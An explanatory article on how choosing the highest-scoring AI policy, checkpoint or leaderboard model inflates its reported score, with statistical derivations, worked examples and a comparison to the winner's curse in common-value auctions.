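# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in choosing the best-scoring AI policy

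## What it means to pick the top-scoring policy

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that appears when someone compares several options using imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler showed this in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), the paper that seems to have given the effect its name. A related term, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Researchers now use it for almost any inflated score of a selected winner.

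AI developers constantly encounter this effect because they usually make many versions of a model, test them all and keep the best. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts in small steps. The trained model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule that maps inputs to outputs or actions. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the agent uses a policy to choose its actions. For a chatbot, the input is a user's message and the action is the reply.

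A single project produces many policies. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, and a number called the *training seed* determines how the random choices turn out. The same recipe with a different seed gives a different policy. Within one run, developers also save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at successive points in training. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied runs that trained existing language models further on worked examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. A developer typically keeps only one, and the choice seems important because the best checkpoint in the median run scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. Different seeds, checkpoints, data and instructions all produce *candidates*, the policies from which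 the developer selects.

The developer chooses a policy by scoring each candidate on a finite set of test items, the *selection set*. A careful developer also sets aside a *held-out set* of items that are never used for choosing. If the items have checkable answers, the score can be the share solved. For qualities that can't be checked this way, such as how good an essay is, developers often use a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how highly a person would rate a response. A score of this kind is a *proxy*, a computable stand-in for what the developer cares about.

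Some notation makes the rest easier. Number the candidates 1 to k. Candidate i has a true value μ_i, the average result it would get on unlimited fresh cases of the task that matters. Nobody ever observes μ_i. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, treats the true value of a business option in the same spirit, as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. What the developer does observe is the measured score V_i:

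V_i = μ_i + error_i

The score V_i is *unbiased* if error_i averages zero for a given μ_i. If the developer scored the same candidate on many newly drawn tests, some scores would be too high and some too low, but their average would approach μ_i. Unbiasedness describes this average, so any one score can still be far from μ_i. The usual measure of how far is the standard error, which is √(μ(1−μ)/n) for a policy that solves a share μ of tasks and is tested on n independent tasks.

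### Ten copies of one model

Take ten exact copies of one model, each of which truly solves 60% of tasks, so that μ_i = 60% for all ten. Test each copy on its own separate draw of 100 tasks. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. A typical set of results, sorted, looks like this:

68, 65, 63, 62, 61, 59, 58, 57, 55, 52

The ten scores average exactly 60%. The test is unbiased and nobody has cheated, but a developer who keeps the best copy and reports its score will report 68%. Over many repetitions, the best of the ten scores averages between 67 and 68%, about seven and a half points above the true rate of 60%. At least one copy scores above 60% in all but about one in five hundred repetitions.

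How can ten unbiased scores give a biased winner? Follow one copy, say the seventh, through thousands of repetitions. Averaged over all of them, its score is 60%. Averaged over only those repetitions in which it comes first, its score is 67 to 68%, because coming first among ten equals takes a lucky draw of tasks. The developer reports a copy's score only in the second kind of case. A passage of Smith and Winkler that a commenter quotes beneath *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts this in terms of conditioning: the estimates are unbiased given the true values, whereas the person choosing knows the estimates and not the true values. (The general proof, and the formula behind the seven and a half points, belong to the question of size.)

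Suppose the developer tests the winning copy again on 100 new tasks. Its expected score is 60%, because the new tasks weren't used to choose it. The copy hasn't got worse since the first test. A single retest still has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the result can easily be 56% or 64%. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found the same limit when they studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. Rescoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

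The effect also appears among real candidates, which are seldom identical. Chang and colleagues split the evaluation items in two, chose the most accurate checkpoint of each run on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 on the other half, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, similarly split the tasks of 14 public leaderboards, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. Ranking on half the tasks is noisier than ranking on the full leaderboard, so this figure tests for the effect but doesn't estimate how wrong the published scores are.

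The example gives each copy its own tasks, but in practice all candidates usually face the same items, so they share part of the error. An easy batch of questions, for instance, raises every score. Hu and Tang's model splits each candidate's error into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part can't change which candidate comes first, and its expected value on a fresh selection set is zero, so only the individual part contributes to the selection effect. For example, ten identical copies that always gave the same answers to the same 100 questions would tie.

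### The right choice and the right number

Picking the top-scoring policy raises two separate questions, whether it is the best candidate and whether its score is accurate. Let w be the chosen policy, V_w its reported score and μ_w its true value. Its *regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus μ_w, and its *overstatement* is V_w − μ_w. Hu and Tang call V_w − μ_w "inflation" and use "overstatement" for an inflated gain between two versions. Experimenters can't observe μ_w, so they need a substitute. Hu and Tang use accuracy on 600 held-out items.

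Either the overstatement or the regret can be large while the other is zero. The ten copies give an overstatement of seven and a half points but no regret, since all the copies are equally good. For the opposite case, suppose that policy A truly solves 70% of tasks but scores 58% by chance, while policy B truly solves 60% and scores 60%. The developer picks B, so the overstatement is zero and the regret is ten points.

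A simulation by Smith and Winkler lets readers follow the two together. It has three options whose estimation errors are normally distributed with standard deviation one, and it varies the gap between the options' true values. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the original paper that replaced disappointment figures a simulation error had made too small. The last column is calculated from their figures. A wrong pick gives up at least one gap in true value, so regret is at least the gap times the chance of a wrong pick.

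| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected overstatement | Chance of picking the best | Expected regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Overstatement is largest when the options are equal and falls steadily as they separate. Regret is zero when they are equal, rises while they are different enough to matter but too close to tell apart, and falls again once the best one stands out. A low chance of picking the best option is therefore not a bad sign in itself. In the top row, that chance is one in three, but regret is zero because the options are equal.

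Zrnic and Fithian (2024) make the same distinction for statistical inference in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. Their main method gives a confidence interval for the true mean of whichever candidate scored highest. They treat the identity and value of the truly best candidate as a further problem.

Whether regret or the overestimate in the winning score matters depends on how the score is used. A developer who must ship one of ten candidates cares about regret, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not change the choice. The overestimate matters when someone compares the winning score with a price, a rival's result or a minimum standard. Suppose a company will release a model only if it solves at least 65% of test tasks. One copy of the model with a true success rate of 60% passes about 18% of the time. If the company tests ten identical copies and submits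 the best score, the model passes about 86% of the time.

Public leaderboards mix both questions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, and in the snapshot that Xu and colleagues examined, it ranked 173 models, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. They estimate that selection inflated that score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the existing tasks and ranked the models again to see which would lead on a different draw of tasks. The two leaders came first with probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third-placed model did so with a probability of 26.4%. It is therefore very uncertain which model is best, but the regret from adopting the wrong one of the three is probably small, because they perform so similarly.

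### Random error and systematic error

So far error_i has been the luck of the draw. Measured scores also contain errors that have nothing to do with luck, and it helps to split the term:

V_i = μ_i + b_i + ε_i

Here ε_i is *random error*, which comes from testing on a finite number of items and averages zero over repeated tests. b_i is *systematic error*, the difference between the score candidate i would get on an unlimited supply of the same kind of items, marked the same way, and its true value on the task that matters. The scores are unbiased when every b_i is zero.

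Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their prompt, provides examples of both random and systematic error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed random error in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also produced something closer to systematic error by training models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks of interest. Whether that increase counts as error depends on the goal. It is a real improvement for a developer who wants to please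 Arena voters, but for one who reads the score as general quality, much of it is the systematic error b_i.

A retest separates random error from systematic error. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much developers gain by privately testing many variants and publishing the best. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the boost diminishes to zero as fresh votes arrive. Whatever the size of the boost, the argument about fresh votes holds for random error, because new votes on a model already chosen amount to a retest. Systematic error remains because the new votes come from the same sort of voter with the same tastes, and a model trained to those tastes will keep winning them.

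Suppose nine candidate policies truly solve 60% of tasks and score 60% on average. A tenth truly solves only 55%, but the automatic grader gives it extra credit for its confident style, so it scores 65% on average. With 100 test tasks per candidate, the tenth gets the top score about one time in three. With 10,000 tasks it almost always does, because the noise shrinks to half a point while the grader's error stays the same. The larger test therefore makes the worse choice more likely. When the tenth is chosen, the developer has a regret of 5 points and an overstatement of 10, and retesting with the same grader gives about 65% again.

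To deal with random error, the developer can use more test items, a fresh test of the winner, or a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme scores back towards the average. These do little or nothing about systematic error, which requires a different measure closer to the task that matters, such as people checking a sample of the answers or results from actual use. A systematic error that is the same for every candidate, such as a grader that is five points too generous to all of them, makes the scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking. An error that differs between candidates is more harmful, because selection then favours whichever policy the grader overrates most. Optimization against a reward model has this same problem.

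## How large the overestimate is and what determines it

Economists have described the same effect in corporate investment, where a company estimates the profit from each project and approves those with the highest estimates. An early account is Brown (1974), *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates*, in the *Journal of Finance*. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains that estimates for approved projects look too optimistic because the company never approves the projects with low estimates. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of large American firms in which 80% of respondents thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high, with 37% attributing this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Selection would make the approved projects disappointing even if every forecaster were honest and skilled.

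Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between an option's actual value and its estimate "postdecision surprise", which can be pleasant or disappointing. Smith and Winkler adopted the term, proved that the surprise is disappointing on average, and calculated its size in simple cases. Their "expected disappointment" is the expected overstatement defined earlier.

### The proof

Let b be the truly best candidate and w the one with the highest score. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out in a few lines, takes three steps:

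1. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, because the winner has the highest score of all. So V_w ≥ V_b.
2. The score of b is unbiased, so its expected value is b's true value, μ_b.
3. No candidate has a higher true value than b. So μ_b ≥ μ_w.

Put together, these give

E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w]

and the winner's expected score is at least its expected true value. The second step works for b but not for w because b's identity doesn't depend on the test. Candidate b is the best one whether it has a lucky day or not, so its good and bad luck average out. The identity of w depends on who was lucky.

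The proof doesn't require normally distributed errors, independent errors or equally accurate scores. It doesn't even require every score to be unbiased, only b's. It also yields an exact expression for the size of the effect:

expected overstatement = E[μ_b − μ_w] + E[V_w − V_b]

The first term is the expected regret. The second is the average margin by which the winner outscores the truly best candidate, which is zero only if the best candidate always comes first or ties for first. Neither term can be negative, so the expected overstatement is never smaller than the expected regret. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a closely related identity for online experiments in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. It compares the winner's score with the winner's own true mean and with the true mean of the best version, and the difference between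 the two errors is the regret.

### Why equal candidates are the worst case

When the three options in Smith and Winkler's simulation have equal true values, the expected overstatement is the average of the highest of three errors, which is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the error. Changing the units or adding a constant to every value does not change this proportion.

The same calculation works for any number of candidates. From here on, N is the number of candidates (written k above) and n is the number of test items. The highest of N errors is below x only if all N are. For independent errors, the probability of this is F(x)^N, where F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. With ten candidates, the chance that every error is less than one standard deviation above zero is 0.84^10, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, at least one candidate scores more than a standard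 deviation too high. The average of the highest of N standard normal errors is usually written κ_N (kappa). Smith and Winkler give its values up to N = 10, and the values below for larger N come from the same formula.

| N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ_N | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

This explains the overestimate for the ten identical copies of one model. Each score had a standard error of 4.9 points, so the expected overestimate of the best score was 1.54 × 4.9, or about 7.5 points.

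For a given set of errors, the overstatement is largest when all N candidates have the same true value, because the candidate with the largest error then always wins. When true values differ, a candidate with a smaller error sometimes wins because it is better, and the overstatement is smaller.

The overstatement falls as the gap between the leading candidate and the others widens. A candidate that is far ahead wins even when its score comes out too low, so the average includes its low scores as well as its high ones, whereas a candidate that is only slightly ahead wins mostly when its score comes out too high.

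The uncorrected figures in Smith and Winkler's original paper made this decline look much too fast. For three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54. At a gap of two, it gave 0.05 instead of 0.21. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted Smith and Winkler to the problem. The inequality above rules out 0.22, because the expected regret at a gap of one is at least 0.27 and the overestimate can't be smaller than the regret. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the uncorrected page.

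### Splitting the winner's lead into gain and luck

Real candidates are neither identical nor evenly spaced, so a more useful model lets their true values vary at random. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation e. The variance of the scores is then s² + e², and the expected lead of the top score over the mean is

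expected measured lead = κ_N × √(s² + e²)

How much of this lead is real depends on the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences:

r = s² / (s² + e²)

Rasmusen derives the expected true value of an option with a given score in this model. It is a weighted average of the score and the mean:

E[μ | V] = r × V + (1 − r) × m

If the test is very accurate, r is close to one and the score can be trusted almost fully. If the test is mostly noise, r is close to zero and a high-scoring candidate is probably close to average. The formula applies to every candidate, including the winner, because once a candidate's score is known, the others' lower scores add no information about its true value. Any high score needs a discount, and the winner has the highest score.

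Applying the formula to the winner splits its lead in two:

- expected real gain = r × measured lead
- expected overstatement = (1 − r) × measured lead = κ_N × e² / √(s² + e²)

For example, a developer might have 20 checkpoints whose true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and test each one on its own set of 400 independent items.

1. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 points, so e² is 6.
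2. The true variance s² is 4, so the variance of the scores is 10 and their standard deviation is 3.16 points.
3. For 20 candidates κ is 1.87, so the winner's expected lead is 1.87 × 3.16, or 5.9 points. It measures about 65.9%.
4. The reliability is 4/10, or 0.4, so the real gain is 0.4 × 5.9, or about 2.4 points. The winner's true success rate is about 62.4%.
5. The other 3.5 points are overstatement.

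The truly best of the 20 checkpoints solves about 60 + 1.87 × 2, or 63.7%, so the expected regret is about 1.4 points. Choosing by score still beat picking a checkpoint at random, which would average 60%.

The next table varies the number of candidates and the length of the test, with the other assumptions unchanged. Rounding sometimes makes the columns differ by 0.1.

| Candidates | Items each | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Regret |
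|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 63.7 | 61.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 400 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 69.9 | 61.4 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 6,400 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Adding candidates raises both the winner's score and its true value, but it raises the score more. Going from 20 to 100 candidates adds 2.0 points to the score and 0.8 to the true value. The reliability is 0.4 however many candidates the developer tries, so 60% of the winner's lead is luck. The overstatement grows slowly because κ_N grows slowly. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it.

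Adding test items lowers the winner's score. With 20 candidates, going from 100 to 1,600 items lowers it from 69.9% to 64.4%, while the winner's true value rises from 61.4% to 63.2%. A developer who switches to a longer test may therefore report lower scores while choosing better models. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the overstatement when noise dominates and cuts it to about a quarter when the test is already accurate.

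Testing 100 candidates on 400 items requires 40,000 answers, while testing 20 candidates on 1,600 items requires 32,000. The winner's true value is about 63.2% in both cases, but its score overstates that value by 4.8 points in the first case and 1.2 points in the second. The second case also requires training 80 fewer candidates.

These figures depend on a model that treats candidates as independent draws. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so 100 of them vary less than 100 separate runs would. Using the model also requires a value for s, which developers never observe directly and have to estimate. A developer who knows nothing about s can still calculate a ceiling by assuming that all 20 checkpoints are equally good, which gives an overstatement of 1.87 × 2.45, or about 4.6 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random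 Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives a looser bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution. For items marked right or wrong, the expected overstatement is at most √(ln N / (2n)), which is about 6.1 points here.

### When the top scorer is still the best choice

If every candidate has the same mean m and the same reliability r, the formula for the expected true value shrinks every score's distance from m by the same proportion, so the candidates stay in the same order. For example, a checkpoint that measures 65.9% has an expected true value of 62.4%, and one that measures 64.5% has an expected true value of 61.8%. The top scorer is therefore still the best choice, and the optimizer's curse affects only the number that the developer reports.

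Berman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations. For two treatments that truly differ by 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, they recommend deploying the one with the higher uncorrected average to keep regret low. When the treatments were equal, the choice didn't matter. Other methods gave the best estimates of the winner's value.

Rasmusen's claim that the order is preserved for symmetric, single-peaked distributions in general seems too broad. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an extremely good candidate, so a candidate with a moderately high score can be the better choice. Scores that average hundreds of right-or-wrong items rarely have such errors, but a score that depends on a few extreme results might.

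Unequal noise is a more common reason for the order to change. Suppose checkpoint A scores 64% on 1,600 items and checkpoint B scores 65% on 100 items, with the same mean of 60% and true spread of 2 points as before. A's reliability is 0.73 and B's is 0.14. The expected true value is 62.9% for A and 60.7% for B, so A is the better choice even though B scored higher.

Choosing by raw score systematically favours candidates like B. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, and ten are tested on 1,600 items and ten on 100, the best score among the well-tested ten is about 1.9 points too high on average, and the best among the poorly tested ten is about 7.5 points too high. The overall winner comes from the poorly tested group about 98% of the time. A developer could easily run into this problem by running a long test on a few favourites and a quick one on everything else. The solution is to compare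 expected true values, which requires the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler propose.

The decision can also change when one of the options already has a well-known value. Rasmusen's own subject is a manager who compares new projects with the company's current way of working, whose profitability is known from experience. If the current option is worth c, which is above the average m of new options, a new option should replace it only if its score is at least

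c + (e² / s²) × (c − m)

In one of Rasmusen's examples, the current option is worth 100, and new options have true values that average 90 with a spread of 15. If the measurement error is also 15, a new option has to measure 110 to be worth adopting. If the error is 40, it has to measure 171.

The same reasoning applies to the 20 checkpoints. Suppose long experience has reliably shown that the model already in use solves 63% of tasks. To justify replacing it, a new checkpoint must score above 63 + (6/4) × 3, or 67.5%. At least one of the 20 will score above 63% about 98% of the time, so a developer who takes the scores at face value will almost always switch. The replacement will be about 0.6 points worse on average. Only about one round in six produces a checkpoint that scores above 67.5%. This higher threshold applies only if the current model's value is known accurately. If the 63% came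 from a noisy test of the same kind, and the current model came from the same pool of candidates, its score would need the same discount as the others.

### Shared errors

The calculations so far assume that each candidate is tested on its own items. Candidates usually share items, which makes the overstatement smaller because their errors tend to be more alike. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the truth by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high or too low equally often, so the average overstatement is zero. The overstatement is largest when the errors always go in opposite directions, because the analyst then always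 picks the overestimated option.

Shared errors are common in business decisions. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If the estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it should, but no plan gains much advantage over the others.

Suppose all the checkpoints in the 20-checkpoint example take the same 400 items, and half of the error variance is shared. Only the unshared half can affect which checkpoint wins, so e² falls from 6 to 3 in the selection formula. The winner now scores about 64.9% and truly solves 62.8%, so the overstatement drops from 3.5 to 2.1 points, and the chosen checkpoint is slightly better. The shared half still typically moves the published score up or down by about 1.7 points. Using the same items for every checkpoint therefore helps to compare them, but it doesn't make the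 winner's score a more precise measure of its absolute ability.

### Watching the scores as they arrive

Developers often watch scores while a test is running, and the overstatement is largest early on. De la Pena and colleagues track several models' total points as items arrive one at a time. They define a *selection premium* for each item, which is the expected gain from picking the leader after seeing the item rather than before.

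Suppose two models are tied and each has an independent 60% chance of solving the next item. If a developer picks one before the item, its expected gain is 0.6 points. If the developer picks the higher scorer afterwards, the expected gain is 0.84 points, because there is an 84% chance that at least one model solves the item. The extra 0.24 points come entirely from luck, because the models are equally good. If one model is already two points ahead, a single item can't change the leader, so it adds nothing to the overestimate.

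The leader's total expected overstatement, in points, is the sum of the premiums for all the items. The premium is largest at the start, when all the models are tied. With equally good models and normally distributed scores, the second item's premium is 41% of the first's, the tenth's is 16%, and from the 26th item on it is below 10%. The total grows in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so the first quarter of a test produces half of the overstatement. For 20 equally good checkpoints that truly solve 60% of items, the leader has about 9 more correct answers than its true rate predicts after 100 items (about 9 percentage points) and about 18 more after 400 (4.6 percentage points). A leaderboard read a quarter of the way through a test therefore shows twice the overstatement, in percentage points, of the full test.

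De la Pena and colleagues also conclude that most of the bias builds up during roughly the first √n items, but their own formula doesn't support this for equally good models. In a 400-item test, the first 20 items produce only about 22% of the total bias. When one model is truly better, though, its lead eventually outgrows the noise, and later items add almost nothing to the bias.

Stopping a test early because of the scores can also inflate the result, even with a single model. Suppose a model solves 60% of items, and its developer stops after the first item if the answer is right and otherwise runs one more. The score is 100% with probability 0.6, 50% with probability 0.24 and 0% otherwise, for an average of 72%. But the expected number of correct answers divided by the expected number of items is 0.84/1.4, which is still 60%, as Wald's equation requires. The average score is too high because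 lucky runs end sooner, so the developer divides their correct answers by fewer items. A developer who stops a test as soon as one checkpoint pulls ahead combines this error with the one from picking the leader. Fixing the number of items in advance removes the error from early stopping, but the leader's score still needs a correction or a fresh test.

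## The winner's curse in auctions and how it differs

In the cases so far, one developer has seen every score and picked the highest. The winner's curse arises when several rivals compete for one thing and each has a separate estimate of its worth. In a *common-value auction*, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value during the bidding. Drilling rights are the standard example, because a tract of seabed holds the same oil whoever drills it. A painting can be different, since part of its value depends on the buyer's taste.

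Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described the effect in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, in the petroleum geology magazine AAPG Explorer, Arco wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. The engineers noted that oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 had earned companies less than a local credit union would have paid. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper by Oren and Williams, supported this argument with a more general mathematical model.

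Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, presented the idea to a broad audience of economists in a column about behaviour that standard theory does not easily explain. He distinguished two ways a winner can be cursed. The winner may pay more than the prize is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than expected.

### Why winning is bad news

Suppose four companies bid for a tract, and each has an unbiased estimate of the tract's value. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $10 million of the true value, and the four errors are independent. The companies know nothing else about the tract, so before the auction every value seems equally plausible (a *diffuse prior*). One company's estimate is $100 million.

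1. Judging by its own estimate alone, the company should expect the tract to be worth 100. The error is as likely to be positive as negative.
2. If all four companies bid in the same way, with higher estimates leading to higher bids, this company wins only if its estimate is the highest.
3. The highest of four evenly spread estimates lies, on average, four fifths of the way up the possible range. The range is 20 wide and starts 10 below the true value, so the highest estimate is 16 − 10, or 6, too high on average.
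4. Winning therefore lowers the tract's expected value to 94.

For n bidders whose errors are uniform within plus or minus E (here a number, not the sign for an expected value), the expected value given that x is the highest estimate is

x − E × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

A company that bids its full estimate of 100 loses 6 on average when it wins. If it bids 94, it breaks even. To make a profit it has to bid less than 94, which also lowers its chance of winning.

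How much lower depends on what the other companies do. Economists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of bidding strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the highest bidder pays its own bid and every company subtracts the same amount c from its estimate. A company that raises its bid by a small amount d pays d more in the one auction in four that it would have won anyway. It also has a d/20 chance of winning an auction that it would otherwise have narrowly lost. In these near ties, its estimate is 5 too high on average, so its average profit is c − 5. In equilibrium, the extra cost equals the extra profit, so (c − 5)/20 = 1/4 and c = 10.

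The company with the estimate of 100 therefore bids 90. It subtracts 6 because winning suggests that its estimate was too high, and another 4 to make a profit. The next table shows how these two amounts change with the number of bidders.

| Bidders | Correction for winning | Further shading for profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
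| 50 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

With more rivals, the winner is likely to have overestimated by more, but competition also forces each company to give up more of its profit. The two effects cancel exactly here because the errors are uniform and the prior is diffuse. Capen and colleagues instead assumed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the highest estimate can be very far off. In AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*, Capen recalled that they chose it partly because they had seen that pattern in actual bids.

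### Auctions in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, tested the effect on 419 MBA students in 12 classes. The students bid on jars of pennies, nickels or paper clips without knowing that each was worth $8. The experimenters told them how many rivals they had, from 3 to 25. The highest bidder paid the bid and received $8. The students' average guess at the value was only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. Yet the average winning bid across the 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

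A few very high bids account for part of this result, and the students had no practice and received no feedback between auctions. The winner bid more than $8, and so lost money, in 26 of the 48 auctions. The number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids, although the winning bid rose by about 18 cents with each additional bidder.

To give bidders practice, Kagel and Levin ran long series of auctions with feedback. In each round they drew a value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it, as in the worked example. A bidder could avoid a loss by bidding the maximum error below the estimate. Bidders started with some cash and had to stop when it ran out. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) surveys the results and those of later experiments with the same design. The maximum error varied between experiments, so profits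 are comparable within each row but not between rows.

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, 4 bidders | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, 7 bidders | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Among newcomers, 82% of winning bids were higher than the prize's expected value given that the winner had the highest estimate, and about 40% went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience made money in small groups but lost money in large ones, because they bid more aggressively when they faced more rivals. Thaler gives slightly different figures for the large groups, a loss of $0.88 against a predicted profit of $4.68, but the pattern is the same.

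Another experiment that Thaler describes produces the curse with only one bidder. A company's value to its present owners is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the value, and they accept any offer that at least matches it. Most people offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company is worth $75 to them on average. But if the owners accept an offer of $60, the company is worth at most $60 to them and $30 on average, so it is worth only $45 to the buyer on average. Every positive offer loses money on average. In a version with 20 rounds and feedback after each, only 5 of 69 students learned to offer a dollar or less.

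### Whether experienced bidders avoid the curse

Many economists doubted that the curse could last, because bidders who kept losing money would learn or go out of business. Hansen and Lott argued that Kagel and Levin's subjects might have been bidding sensibly, because a bidder who can't lose more than a small cash balance has a reason to gamble. Kagel replied convincingly that almost all the bidders had enough cash to make overbidding a bad gamble, and that other researchers found similar overbidding after almost eliminating bankruptcies. Limited losses would also encourage the most overbidding in small groups, but the subjects overbid most in large ones.

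Practice clearly helps, since very experienced bidders rarely bid more than the prize was worth, on average, to a winner. But they still earned only half of the equilibrium profit in groups of four and a fifth of it in groups of seven. After each round they saw every bid, every estimate and the true value, which is much better feedback than companies usually get.

Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran auctions in which the lowest bid won, as in construction contracts, and found that managers from construction firms did no better than students. The researchers suggest that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that did not work in the laboratory.

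The way bidders think about the problem may also matter. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares auctions in which the prize's value is uncertain with strategically equivalent ones in which a probability is uncertain. Subjects bid much more when the value was uncertain, and tended to bid more than the prize's expected value given their own estimate. Someone who only forgot that winning suggests their estimate was too high would bid exactly that expected value, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

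Evidence from real oil leases is harder to interpret. Thaler cites a study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969, which found that only 22% were profitable and that the average loss was $192,128 per lease at a 12.5% discount rate. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same sales with a 5% real discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that the companies made money. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less if their rivals' bids had stayed the same, and that the median bidder should have bid 68% of what it did. This is better evidence of overbidding than the disputed profit figures, though it depends on the researchers' estimates of what each tract was worth.

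Even so, the companies may not have reasoned badly. Kagel reports that average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, while most tracts attracted fewer than six bids. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred the explanation that companies corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more. Companies can also overreact to the curse. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, a working paper on offshore leases, shows that fear of it can stop companies from bidding at all.

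### One prize or many options

The two curses differ mainly in how many true values there are. An auction has one prize and many estimates of it, whereas a developer has many candidates, each with its own true value.

| | Bidder in a common-value auction | Developer choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimates measure | One prize | A different candidate each |
| What the decision-maker sees | Its own estimate | Every score |
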